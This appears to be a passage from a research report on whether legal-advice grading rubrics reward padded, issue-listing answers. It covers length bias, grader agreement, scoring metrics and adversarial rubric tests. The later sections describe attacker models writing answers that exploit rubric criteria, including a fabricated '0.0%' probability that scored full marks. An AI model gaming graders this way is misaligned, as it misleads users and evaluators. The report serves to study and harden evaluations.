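This changes how to read the main result, because the lawyers' 66.9 per cent is also almost exactly the rate at which they chose the longer answer. Lawyers with seven years' experience or less chose the higher-level answer about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for those with twenty years or more. Perhaps senior lawyers value brevity more, but the most senior group had only seven people, and they may simply have disagreed with one another.

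To separate length from quality, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the intermediate one, as much longer than the excellent answer as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the new intermediate answer had about 2,250. In the original pairs, these lawyers had preferred the excellent answer 70.3 per cent of the time. With the lengths reversed, they preferred it 43.7 per cent of the time, so they chose the longer answer more often than not, even though the model had been prompted to write it at lower quality.

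The researchers then divided the original preference into two parts. Let *L* be the part that goes with length and *Q* the rest. Before the reversal length helps the excellent answer, and afterwards it hurts:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two rates gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves *Q* = 7.0. About 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage over a coin flip was therefore associated with length. The model implies that the excellent answer would have won 57 per cent of the time if length had favoured neither side. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the advantage unrelated to length is wide, running from 5.8 to 56.5 per cent.

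The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write three times as many words will probably add some useful analysis, and a lawyer who prefers the result may be responding to that. The 66 per cent is therefore the share associated with length, and some of it may reflect better analysis. There is also a hint in the original pairs that lawyers weren't judging by length alone. The excellent or good answer did about as well when it was a little longer than the other answer as when it was more than 960 words longer.

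Still, the result is a problem for this report's test. If an enumerative answer is 900 words long and the focused advice is 300, lawyers may favour the enumerative answer partly for its length. The tester would then find no inversion and would clear a rubric that shares the experts' bias towards length.

### Why the study leaves enumeration open

None of the 51 lawyers saw an answer written to list everything. At every level, the prompt called for a concise answer that included only what each section needed. The prompt for the longer answers called for more depth and commitment as well as more complete coverage. A kitchen-sink answer is longer because it adds issues, and it makes no commitment.

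Two explanations fit the lawyers' choices equally well. The lawyers may have treated length as a sign of thoroughness, in which case they might also favor an answer that covers thirty issues in two sentences each. Or they may have valued the additional analysis, in which case such an answer should not impress them. Distinguishing the two would require showing lawyers an answer that lists many issues beside a focused one of the same length. An easier first step is to count the issues in the answers the researchers released and check whether the lawyers' choices correlate with the number of issues or only with the number of words.

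The main study varied all six qualities together, but an answer that lists everything is strong on completeness and weak on judgment. An additional experiment came closer to testing such answers by generating ones that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 evaluated 1,500 pairs of them. In direct comparison, it chose the answer with the higher average level across the six qualities 58 per cent of the time, while its rubric scores favoured that answer 45 per cent of the time. The gap between the methods was about as large as before. But no lawyer judged these pairs, and averaging the qualities gives a missing conclusion no more weight than a missing nuance, though few clients would consider them equally serious.

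Nagl raises a related objection to using the study as a case against rubrics, arguing that real answers differ in which issues they cover and that rubrics capture those differences well. The objection is fair, but such a rubric also counts those issues when an answer only lists them.

### How far legal graders disagree

Even without the problem of length, one lawyer's opinion is a weak standard. The oldest evidence is from *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), which collected 80 answers to one contracts question from 16 US law schools and had each participating professor grade all of them on a five-point scale. According to Nagl, 17 professors took part, without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58. Reliability here is an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences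 between the answers rather than from the graders. The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

A standard formula connects the two numbers. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.58 and *k* = 17, this gives 0.96. Three professors would reach about 0.81 and five about 0.87. But averaging removes only disagreements that cancel out, so if all 17 professors favour long answers, their average will reliably favour long answers too.

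Nagl also reviews German evidence of this disagreement, measured in grade points. Fifteen or sixteen correctors each graded the same 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of graders, so it overstates the typical disagreement. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, two correctors picked at random would differ by about two points on average.

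More recent studies give similar results. Three blind reviewers graded 45 solutions for BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, and the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, agreement among three examiners was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. Agreement was moderate, at 0.44, on the few JudgmentBench answers that more than one lawyer scored with the rubric.

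A detailed marking scheme usually helps graders agree. In a German public-law mock exam, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. But a stress test of a rubric can't get its baseline this way, because lawyers who follow the rubric can't provide an independent check on it.

These are mostly studies of absolute grades, and choosing between two answers may be easier. JudgmentBench offers only limited support for that idea. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3 per cent of the time. They would have agreed 55.7 per cent of the time if each had picked the higher level with a fixed probability of 66.9 per cent, whatever the task, so there is little sign that lawyers agreed especially often on particular tasks. The 55.3 per cent figure probably understates how often they would agree on identical texts, because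 they generally saw different versions of the answers. Two lawyers compared the same pair of texts only three times, which is too few to estimate the size of the understatement.

### What an expert baseline needs

To find out whether lawyers prefer the focused advice, a tester should show the same two texts to lawyers who practise in the relevant field. The lawyers should work separately, without the rubric, the scores or any hint of which answer is meant to be bad. They shouldn't see each other's choices either, because graders drift towards a grade they have already seen. The tester should ask "Which of these would you send to this client?" rather than "Which is the stronger work product?", since another lawyer may welcome a list that would leave the founder unsure what to do.

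The tester needs more lawyers when the difference between the answers is less clear. The table shows how often a majority will choose the answer that lawyers in general prefer, assuming independent votes. The first column uses the rate from JudgmentBench, where the differences were deliberately subtle. The second assumes that 85 per cent of lawyers share the preference, which seems plausible when advice is compared with a bare list of headings, though nobody has measured it.

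| Lawyers per pair | 66.9% share the preference | 85% share the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Three lawyers are therefore enough when the better answer is obvious, but not when an answer that lists everything also reads well. A panel of language models costs much less, but models that choose the longer answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time are a poor substitute for lawyers until somebody has tested them on pairs of equal length.

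The second requirement is that the answers be equally long. For the founder, the tester could compare a 600-word kitchen-sink answer with 600 words of focused advice. The focused answer should use the extra words for useful detail, such as how to carry out her contract search and how she could keep the engineer away from payments work, because repetition would make it worse. An issue list may have only 60 words, so it should be compared with a reply of three or four sentences. The layout should match too, because in JudgmentBench a simple statistical model could partly predict the lawyers' choices from surface features such as word count, headings and list items.

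If it isn't practical to make the two answers equally long, the tester can run the comparison twice, once with the focused answer shorter and once with it longer, and average the two rates. For example, if lawyers choose the focused answer 60 per cent of the time when it is shorter and 90 per cent when it is longer, the average is 75 per cent. This estimates their preference at equal length, under the same symmetry assumption as before. If lawyers choose the focused answer more often than not in both conditions, the tester can conclude without that assumption that length doesn't explain the preference.

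Each lawyer should also explain the choice in a sentence or two before learning what the others chose. (In JudgmentBench, comments were optional.) The explanations show whether a preference is related to breadth or to some other fault, such as an error of law that the earlier review missed. They can also provide evidence against what the tester expected. For example, a lawyer might prefer the long answer because it warns about a court order that could stop the engineer from starting. The focused advice lacks that warning, and the rubric may be right to reward it.

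Finally, the tester should call an answer expert-preferred only when a clear majority chose it, and should fix the threshold before collecting any votes. If nine lawyers chose by flipping coins, at least seven would choose the focused answer 9 per cent of the time, producing on average two or three false majorities over 30 tasks. Requiring eight votes instead of seven cuts the rate to about 2 per cent, or on average less than one false majority over 30 tasks.

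The tester should leave tasks without a clear majority out of the count of inversions, but report how many there were and why the lawyers split. Minority views should be recorded because they can be defensible, as one examiner's reading was in the Thai study where the grading rules were silent. Excluding these tasks also means the result applies only to questions on which lawyers largely agree. If half the tasks are excluded, the tester won't know whether the rubric rewards listing on them, and they are likely to include the questions where deciding what to leave out is hardest.

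## How is a rubric's resistance to enumeration calculated?

Suppose a tester has 40 tasks, and on each a clear majority of lawyers preferred a focused answer to an enumerative one. A grader has scored both answers against the rubric. The tester can summarise these 40 pairs of scores in several ways, and a rubric that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Inversion rate, margin and gain per issue

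The inversion rate is the share of tasks that turn out to be inversions. If *R*(*E<sub>i</sub>*) is the score of the expert-preferred answer on task *i* and *R*(*L<sub>i</sub>*) is the score of the enumerative answer, then over *n* tasks

$$\text{inversion rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } R(L_i) \ge R(E_i)}{n}$$

Ties count against the rubric, because training a model on tied scores doesn't favour the better answer. In a hypothetical case, 14 inversions in 40 tasks give an inversion rate of 35 per cent.

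The rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. The list of twenty issues beat the founder's focused advice by 0.375, but another list might win by only 0.01 and lose if the grader ran again. The tester should therefore grade every answer several times, average the scores, and report how many inversions have margins smaller than the usual variation between runs.

The mean score margin measures the size of the lead:

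$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R(E_i) - R(L_i)\big)$$

Suppose the expert-preferred answers lead by an average of 0.20 on 26 tasks and trail by an average of 0.15 on the other 14. The mean margin is then (26 × 0.20 − 14 × 0.15) / 40, or about 0.08 in their favour. This positive mean is misleading on its own, because GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, compares answers to the same question. The lead on 26 tasks would not stop it from rewarding lists on the other 14.

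The gain per added issue comes from the padded series, in which the tester adds marginal issues to a sound answer in steps. If *R<sub>k</sub>* is the score after *k* additions and *C<sub>k</sub>* is the score of the control answer of the same length with no new issues, the gain is

$$G_k = \frac{R_k - C_k}{k}$$

For the founder, 20 random additions raised the expected score from 0.50 to 0.92. If the control stays at 0.50, each added issue adds an average of 0.021, or a sixth of a rubric point. A writer who guesses well will gain more at first. If the first five additions include all four of the missing rubric issues, *G*<sub>5</sub> is 0.10 and the next fifteen add nothing to the score. The tester should therefore report the gain at each step.

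A rubric can have no inversions and still pay for padding, as the founder's rubric did with uneven weights. A gain of zero can also mislead, because an answer that already meets every criterion has nothing left to gain. (Two related measures come up later: the verified fool rate in adversarial tests and the exploitation rate during training.)

### How many tasks a claim needs

Forty tasks are only a sample of the questions a rubric might be used for. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed count. If the observed rate is *p*,

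$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 14 inversions in 40 tasks, the interval runs from about 22 to 50 per cent. More tasks narrow it slowly.

| Tasks | Inversions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 22% to 50% |
| 80 | 28 | 25% to 46% |
| 160 | 56 | 28% to 43% |
| 360 | 126 | 30% to 40% |

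Forty tasks are enough to claim that lists win on at least a fifth of such questions. At the same observed rate, the tester needs about 80 tasks to claim at least a quarter and more than 3,000 to claim at least a third.

Clearing a rubric also takes a fair number of tasks. If the tester finds no inversions in 40 tasks, the upper limit is still almost 9 per cent. Bringing it below 5 per cent takes 73 tasks with no inversions.

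These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the tester writes a kitchen-sink answer, a hedge-everything answer and an issue list for each of the 40 tasks, there are 120 comparisons but still only 40 tasks, and each type of answer should get its own rate. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the lawyers' choices or for the tasks the tester dropped because the lawyers were split.

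To estimate how much the mean margin varies, the tester can use the bootstrap. This involves drawing 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, then recalculating the mean margin, and doing this thousands of times. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the standard errors of its scores.

### Recall, precision and F1

Comparing scores reveals that a list won, but not how much of it was surplus. For that, the tester needs the answer's recall (the share of expected issues raised) and precision (the share of raised issues that belong). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are. For the founder, with the rubric's eight issues as the standard:

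| Answer | Issues raised | In the rubric | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused advice | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| List of twenty | 20 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Focused advice with the list underneath | 21 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The original rubric measured only recall and ranked the focused advice last. F1 ranks it first, and pasting the list under the advice now lowers its score.

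F1 still rewards some guesses. When each match counts once, F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the combined number of raised and expected issues. Raising another issue therefore increases the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. For the focused advice, that threshold is one in three, so adding a random marginal issue with a one-in-six chance lowers the expected score. If a poor answer has an F1 of 0.20, any guess with more than a one-in-ten chance raises it on average.

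F1 also depends on what counts as one issue. Suppose the thirteen surplus headings are merged into two, "employment compliance" and "corporate matters". The list now raises nine issues, seven of which match, and its F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.82 although the founder is no better off. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract issues from Italian tax judgments, and they require it to write each issue as a self-contained question beginning with "whether". This rule would prevent the merging, because "employment compliance" is not such a question, and rewriting the two headings as several such questions would restore the original count.

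Xie and colleagues use a language model to decide which issues match, in two stages. For each issue an answer raises, the model finds the most similar issue on the experts' list, then applies a stricter test of whether the two concern the same dispute. They chose this grader after it agreed with expert judgments on 103 issues from 20 cases better than measures of word overlap or general similarity did. A tester who copies the method should count two versions of the same issue as one match. Otherwise, repeating an issue could raise an answer's precision.

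Human matching also needs checking. Piccioli and colleagues had two tax law experts annotate 50 judgments, 20 of which both annotated independently. This overlap let them compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

Matching against the rubric would also understate precision when an answer raises a valid issue that the rubric's author forgot. In medicine, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) avoids this by having a clinician judge whether each issue the system raised was correct. Its measure of recall is much coarser, with 1 for missing nothing, 0.5 for finding only some issues, and 0 for finding none. The founder's focused advice and the list would both get 0.5, although the advice misses four issues and the list misses one.

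Some studies define "precision" differently. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which concerns general factual writing, uses it to measure how far the evidence supports an answer's claims. An answer that lists everything could score perfectly on that measure if its law is correct, even if little of it matters to the client.

Most importantly, issue counts don't measure how an answer uses the issues. An F1 of 1.00, well above the focused advice's score, can come from a bare list of exactly the eight rubric issues, or from an answer that hedges on all eight and recommends nothing. F1 therefore can't replace the lawyers' preference or criteria that require an answer to reach a conclusion.

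### What two legal benchmarks count

A benchmark can report precision and still fail to detect irrelevant issues. ExpertLongBench contains 1,050 samples of long expert writing, including summaries of US civil rights cases and statements of fact for child welfare appeals. For the case summaries, legal researchers helped write a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the judge's name.

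To score a summary, a language model extracts the text that belongs under each item, or writes "N/A" if there is none. It does the same for a summary written by a legal expert. GPT-4o then checks whether each version of an item contains everything in the other. Recall is the share of items for which the scored summary's text contains everything in the expert's text. Precision is the share for which the expert's text contains everything in the scored summary's text.

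This does penalise surplus material within an item. Suppose the plaintiffs sought only an injunction, but a summary lists an injunction, damages and a declaratory judgment. The item passes the recall test because it includes the injunction, but fails the precision test because the expert's text doesn't mention damages. An answer that hedges between several outcomes would fail the precision test for the same reason.

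However, precision doesn't seem to account for material that fits none of the 26 items. The extraction prompts cover only listed items, so a paragraph about an irrelevant tax question would probably never reach GPT-4o. Ruan and colleagues don't discuss this consequence, but a tester could check it by adding such paragraphs and seeing whether precision changes. Their prompt for a financial task, by contrast, requires every statement to be classified and puts those that fit no specific item under a broader heading. A legal version could put unmatched statements under "other issues" and count them. *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark outside law, offers another option. Its grader checks an answer for required claims and for irrelevant content, then gives a single score from 0 to 3, which makes it harder to tell whether missing claims or irrelevant content lowered the score.

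The case summaries show that a model can address an item without getting it right. Eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote something under 84 to 96 per cent of the items, but their F1 scores ranged from 2.8 to 16.5 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the strict comparison, in which one missing date can fail an item. Even so, a rubric that gave credit for any text under the right heading would have scored these summaries as nearly complete.

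Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of showing the writer the checklist. On the statements of fact, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 6.2 to 32.5 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.9 to 28.6 per cent. A good statement should contain the checklist items, so this wasn't gaming. But with differences this large, a tester should report question-only and rubric-aware answers separately, because an average wouldn't represent performance in either condition.

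LEGIT, the dataset behind *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, takes its criteria from about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turns each judgment into a tree. The plaintiff's claim and the court's final order are at the top, and the arguments on which the claim depends are below, each with the court's conclusion. In one case, a family claims on a life insurance policy. Whether the insurer must pay depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

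An answer earns 5 points for predicting the final order. If the tree has *N* issues below the top, the answer also earns 2/*N* points for each issue it covers and another 3/*N* if it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. The grader goes through the tree one issue at a time, so an answer loses no points for raising issues that aren't in the tree.

With eight issues, an answer that predicts the right order and handles four issues correctly scores 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5. A list that names all eight but gives no conclusions scores only 2. LEGIT would resist bare lists fairly well, because most of its points require conclusions. But it still rewards padding, since pasting the list under the first answer raises that answer's score to 8.5.

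### Finding the cause of an inversion

Grader error or a gap in the rubric can cause an inversion. To find out which, the tester first has both answers regraded by stronger graders, ideally lawyers who apply the rubric one criterion at a time. If the answer that experts preferred now wins, grader error caused the inversion.

The tester should choose a grading model by its agreement with lawyers on a sample of criteria, since a larger model isn't necessarily a better grader. When lawyers and models applied LEGIT's criteria to the same answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave credit where the lawyers refused it, and rarely did the opposite. It tended to accept legal concepts that were similar to the required one but different in law. This leniency probably helps enumerative answers most, since a long list contains many near misses. Larger versions of some models were more lenient than smaller ones,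 although very small models were unreliable. Gemma 3's agreement with the lawyers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.53 for the 12-billion version, compared with 0.87 between two groups of lawyers.

On some legal tasks, regrading once with another model won't settle much. In ExpertLongBench, other graders' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at an average of only 0.43 on the statements of fact, compared with 0.98 on descriptions of molecules. Scores on the statements of fact were all very low, which leaves less variation to correlate, but lawyers should still decide the disputed criteria.

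The tester should regrade all 40 tasks, not just the 14 with inversions. Suppose the stronger grader removes five inversions but creates two others by taking unearned credit away from two focused answers. There are now 11 inversions, or 27.5 per cent of the 40 tasks. A tester who regraded only the original 14 would have missed the two new inversions and reported nine.

For the remaining 11 pairs, a lawyer who hasn't seen the rubric compares the two answers and writes down what is wrong with the enumerative one. The tester then checks whether the rubric penalises each fault or withholds points for it. For the founder's list, the lawyer might write that it omits whether the companies compete, includes thirteen irrelevant issues and doesn't say whether she may hire the engineer. The rubric withholds a point for the first fault but has no criterion for the other two, so it has two gaps. If the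 lawyer instead prefers the enumerative answer, the tester should return the pair to the panel, because the original preference may have been wrong.

Sometimes the rubric has a criterion for every fault but gives the important faults too few points. The tester should record this weighting problem separately because adding criteria won't fix it.

The tester can also trace an inversion to particular criteria. In the notation of the normalised score, with *P* for the total of the positive points, the contribution of criterion *j* to the enumerative answer's lead is

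$$a_j = \frac{p_j\,\big(g_j(L) - g_j(E)\big)}{P}$$

where *g<sub>j</sub>*(*L*) and *g<sub>j</sub>*(*E*) are the grader's decisions on the two answers. The contributions add up to the whole lead. The founder's list gains an eighth on each of four criteria (trade secrets, soliciting colleagues or customers, the court order, and what the engineer received for his promise) and loses an eighth on competition, which makes 0.375.

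Grouping criteria by type shows which types to examine across many tasks. In the invented case, the enumerative answers led by an average of 0.15 on the original 14 inversions. That lead might break down by type as follows.

| Type of criterion | Average contribution to the lead |
|---|---|
| Names an issue | +0.24 |
| Includes a disclaimer | +0.05 |
| Applies the law to the facts | −0.08 |
| Reaches a particular conclusion | −0.05 |
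| Penalises an error | −0.01 |

Here the criteria that require only naming an issue account for more than the entire lead, so the tester would examine those first. But some of them may be good criteria, like the founder's criterion on the risk of a court order.

### Why a high correlation proves little

Benchmark builders often defend a rubric by showing that its scores correlate with experts' scores. A rubric can pass that test and still give a list the higher score on every task, because the test usually includes only ordinary answers. Writers of ordinary answers who spot more of the right issues often analyse them better too, so the number of issues spotted is a rough measure of quality.

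Suppose four ordinary answers to each question cover one, two, three and four of a rubric's eight issues, and experts give them 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. The correlation between issues covered and expert marks is 1.0. Suppose each question also has a list that covers seven issues but gets only 2 out of 10 from the experts. The list scores higher on the rubric than the best ordinary answer every time, so the inversion rate is 100 per cent.

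If one answer in five lists everything, the correlation falls to about zero and the problem is obvious. If only one in a hundred does, the correlation is still 0.87, high enough that most benchmark builders would be happy to publish it.

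## What have adversarial tests of rubrics found?

Ordinary answers may not reveal a rubric's weaknesses, so three studies from 2026 test rubrics with answers written to exploit them. None of the studies scores legal advice against a lawyer's rubric, and none tests answers whose only fault is breadth. They are still relevant to the founder's test because they show how much the results depend on who checks the answers, and what goes wrong when a rubric simply penalises hedging.

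### Attacking one criterion at a time

*PReMISE*, by researchers at Amazon, tests rubrics whose criteria apply to many different questions. For each criterion, an attacker language model writes answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model grades each answer on that criterion from 0 to 10. If the answer scores at least 7, a third model, the verifier, labels it as genuine or as exploiting the criterion. The verifier is not shown the score.

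For example, one criterion requires an answer to derive its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker can exploit it with citations and technical vocabulary that don't support those claims.

The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that both score highly and get the exploiting label:

$$\text{VFR}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(p_i, x_i, r) \ge \tau\big]\; V(p_i, x_i, r)$$

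Here *J* is the grader's score for answer *x<sub>i</sub>* to prompt *p<sub>i</sub>* under criterion *r*, and *τ* is the threshold of 7. *V* is 1 if the verifier finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran 500 attacks per criterion. If 300 of them scored 7 or more and the verifier found exploits in 232 of those, the rate would be 232/500, or 46.4 per cent. The denominator includes failed attacks, so a weak attacker makes a criterion look safer than it is.

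In the founder's case, an attacker could try to meet the trade secrets criterion with the single sentence "Trade secrets may be relevant." The attack succeeds if the grader gives credit and a lawyer finds that the founder would learn nothing about her risk from the sentence. But the method would miss the thirteen irrelevant headings in the list of twenty, because no criterion covers them. It also doesn't compare the attack with a better answer. A fool rate can identify criteria that are too easy to meet, while the inversion rate shows whether listing issues raises the score of a whole answer.

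### Agreement between graders

The researchers applied the test to rubrics from five existing methods and from their own. Four of the existing methods (Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric) derive criteria from people's choices between answers. The fifth, AgentEval, starts from a description of the task. The researchers also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far three grading models agreed when they used each rubric. The table gives averages over four general chat datasets.

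| Source of the rubric | Agreement (alpha) | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

High agreement doesn't guarantee a low fool rate. The correlation between agreement and fool rate is about 0.4, so the rubrics that produced more agreement were, if anything, easier to fool, though six rubrics are too few to establish a trend. In the HH-RLHF collection, Inverse CAI and AgentEval both had an agreement of 0.81, but their fool rates were 69 per cent and 30 per cent respectively.

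Ten graders using an issue-spotting rubric will agree that a list contains the words "trade secrets", but their agreement is not evidence that the list helps the client.

A rubric can also have a low fool rate because its criteria rarely apply, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Auto-Rubric has the lowest rate in the table, but in the collection where the researchers measured this, its criteria applied to only about 3 per cent of prompts on average. The researchers suggest that precise criteria are easier to attack because they give the attacker a clear target. Many legal criteria, such as "Identifies the risk of a court order", are precise about the topic but leave open what the answer must do with it.

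### What repair changed

The researchers then had a model rewrite the criteria, for example by adding a clause on what not to reward or a cap on the score. In the constrained version, they accepted a rewrite only if it lowered the fool rate on a separate set of data without lowering agreement there. In the unconstrained version, they dropped the condition on agreement. (RubricArmor and Rubricon also revise rubrics in response to weak or adversarial answers.)

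| Version of the PReMISE rubric | Verified fool rate | Agreement (alpha) | Picks the answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Constrained rewriting | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Unconstrained rewriting | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |
| Selection by human preference | 43.2% | 0.499 | 68.6% |

Constrained rewriting cut the fool rate by about ten points with almost no loss in agreement, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. The last column did not change, so the rewritten criteria were no better at identifying the answer that people preferred.

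The last row shows a different repair, which drops criteria that don't favour the preferred answers. It improved the match with human preferences but lowered the fool rate by only three points. A tester who repairs a legal rubric should therefore measure its resistance to attack separately from its agreement with lawyers' choices.

### How far to trust the verifier

All these rates depend on the verifier's labels. To check them, the researchers had three people label 42 answers that had scored 7 or more, 25 of them attacks and 17 ordinary answers. The majority labelled 19 as exploiting. The verifier labelled 22 as exploiting, including 6 that the majority considered genuine, and missed 3 of the 19. If it overcounts by the same proportion elsewhere, the rate of 46.4 per cent before repair would be closer to 40 per cent, but 42 answers are too few to correct the figure confidently.

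Most of the answers the verifier wrongly flagged were technically correct but written in a suspicious style. The same problem is likely in legal testing, where a model may misclassify a good exhaustive answer as gaming because it is long and careful. Human judges rated 6 of the 25 attacks as good answers, so the attacker sometimes did the task well by accident, as the writer of an answer that lists everything sometimes does.

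The paper is also unclear about what the verifier is given. According to the main text, it isn't given the attack strategy or the score. According to an appendix, it isn't told which criterion the attacker targeted. A verifier that lacks the criterion can't really judge whether the answer violates that criterion's purpose and can only look for general signs of gaming.

### Rubrics written from several points of view

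A rubric can have gaps because its writer considered the answer from only one perspective. *Many Voices, One Reward* compares rubrics that a model writes as a single generic evaluator with rubrics that pool criteria from five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist.

In the rubric-hacking experiment, the researchers had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, write both kinds of rubric for each of 400 prompts. For each rubric, GPT-4o then wrote an answer meant to satisfy every criterion but be poor in every respect the criteria left out. GPT-4o also rated the overall quality of these answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric. A high rating is a sign of a good rubric, because even an answer written to exploit it had to be decent.

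The researchers conclude that single-evaluator rubrics let low-quality answers pass, but they present the ratings only in a chart, so it is hard to tell how much adding roles helps. The same model wrote and rated the answers, and the published procedure includes no check that the answers passed their rubrics.

The longer rubric may also have an advantage simply because it has more criteria, regardless of its different points of view. Each role contributes three to seven criteria, so the pooled rubric can have more than 30, and an answer that has to satisfy 30 criteria will probably be better than one that has to satisfy nine. The researchers controlled for this in another experiment, on how well rubrics identify the better answer. They pooled five runs of the single evaluator, and the five roles still did better (51.2 against 43.9 per cent on the benchmark RewardBench-2). They describe no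 such control for the hacking experiment.

In the paper's example that comes close to enumeration, a user asks for the investment strategy and operating history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The single-evaluator rubric weights listing all the companies most heavily, and the answer that passes it briefly describes Apple, Amazon and others in turn. The five-role rubric gives the most weight to admitting that full coverage is impractical and offering a method instead of an exhaustive list. Unlike the founder, however, this user asked for a list.

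The user's role is probably the most useful one for a legal rubric. Its instructions have the model check whether the reader can act on the answer and whether the answer wasted the reader's time. In the founder's case, a criterion based on this role could require a recommendation on whether to make the offer. All three types of enumerative answer would fail that criterion.

Adding roles could also make a rubric more likely to reward answers that list everything. If an employment lawyer, a tax lawyer and an immigration lawyer each contribute presence criteria, the rubric will reward an answer that covers all three fields. The hacking experiment might not reveal this, because GPT-4o's instructions were to treat completeness and depth as quality, with no mention of irrelevant material.

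### When a rubric rewards fabrication

Rubrics can also reward a firm conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 tasks that press for a conclusion nobody can honestly draw from the supplied documents. Each task has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make.

A language model first writes a rubric from the question and the documents. It doesn't see the certificate, and nothing in its instructions suggests that the question has no answer. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Opus 5 checks the attack against the certificate. If *a\** is the attack, *a*<sub>0</sub> the honest answer and *J* the rubric score, the rubric counts as exploited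 when

$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad \text{and } a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

The first condition is the same as for an inversion, including the rule for ties, except that the honest answer replaces the expert-preferred one.

One task asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no probability. The adversarial answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any figure, scored 36.

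Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The share exploited ranged from 8 per cent for Opus 5 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. For the three models with results by type of task, most exploits came from tasks where the evidence was insufficient, with rates of 52 to 60 per cent, compared with 16 to 24 per cent where credible sources conflicted.

Another type of task asks for a complete list that the documents can't support. Attackers exploited between 0 and 16 per cent of the rubrics for these tasks. But an answer fails such a task by claiming that its list is complete, not by including irrelevant items.

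The low overall rates are less reassuring than they look, because the rubrics almost never ranked an attack that violated a certificate below the honest answer. In the stored records from all the test runs, 514 of the 522 attacks that violated a certificate scored at least as high as the honest answer. In the other cases, about three-quarters of the total, the attack stayed within the evidence, perhaps because the rubric made honesty the best strategy.

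Rubrics did better in a small experiment without an attacker. Claude Sonnet answered 18 hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubric. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest. In each of the other 13, the answer that scored highest under a generated rubric was honest. A legal tester might see a similar difference between writers who see only the question and writers who also know the rubric, although 13 tasks from one model are little evidence.

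The exploitation rate depended heavily on the choice of verifier. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, kept the attacks and scores fixed, and changed only the model that compared the attacks with the certificates. The rate was 33 per cent with Opus 5, 76 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol and 67 per cent with Gemini-3.8-flash. Nobody established which verifier was right. All three had a written certificate, whereas a model judging whether legal advice is too broad would usually have much less guidance. A tester who must use models as verifiers should report results from several and have lawyers settle the disagreements.

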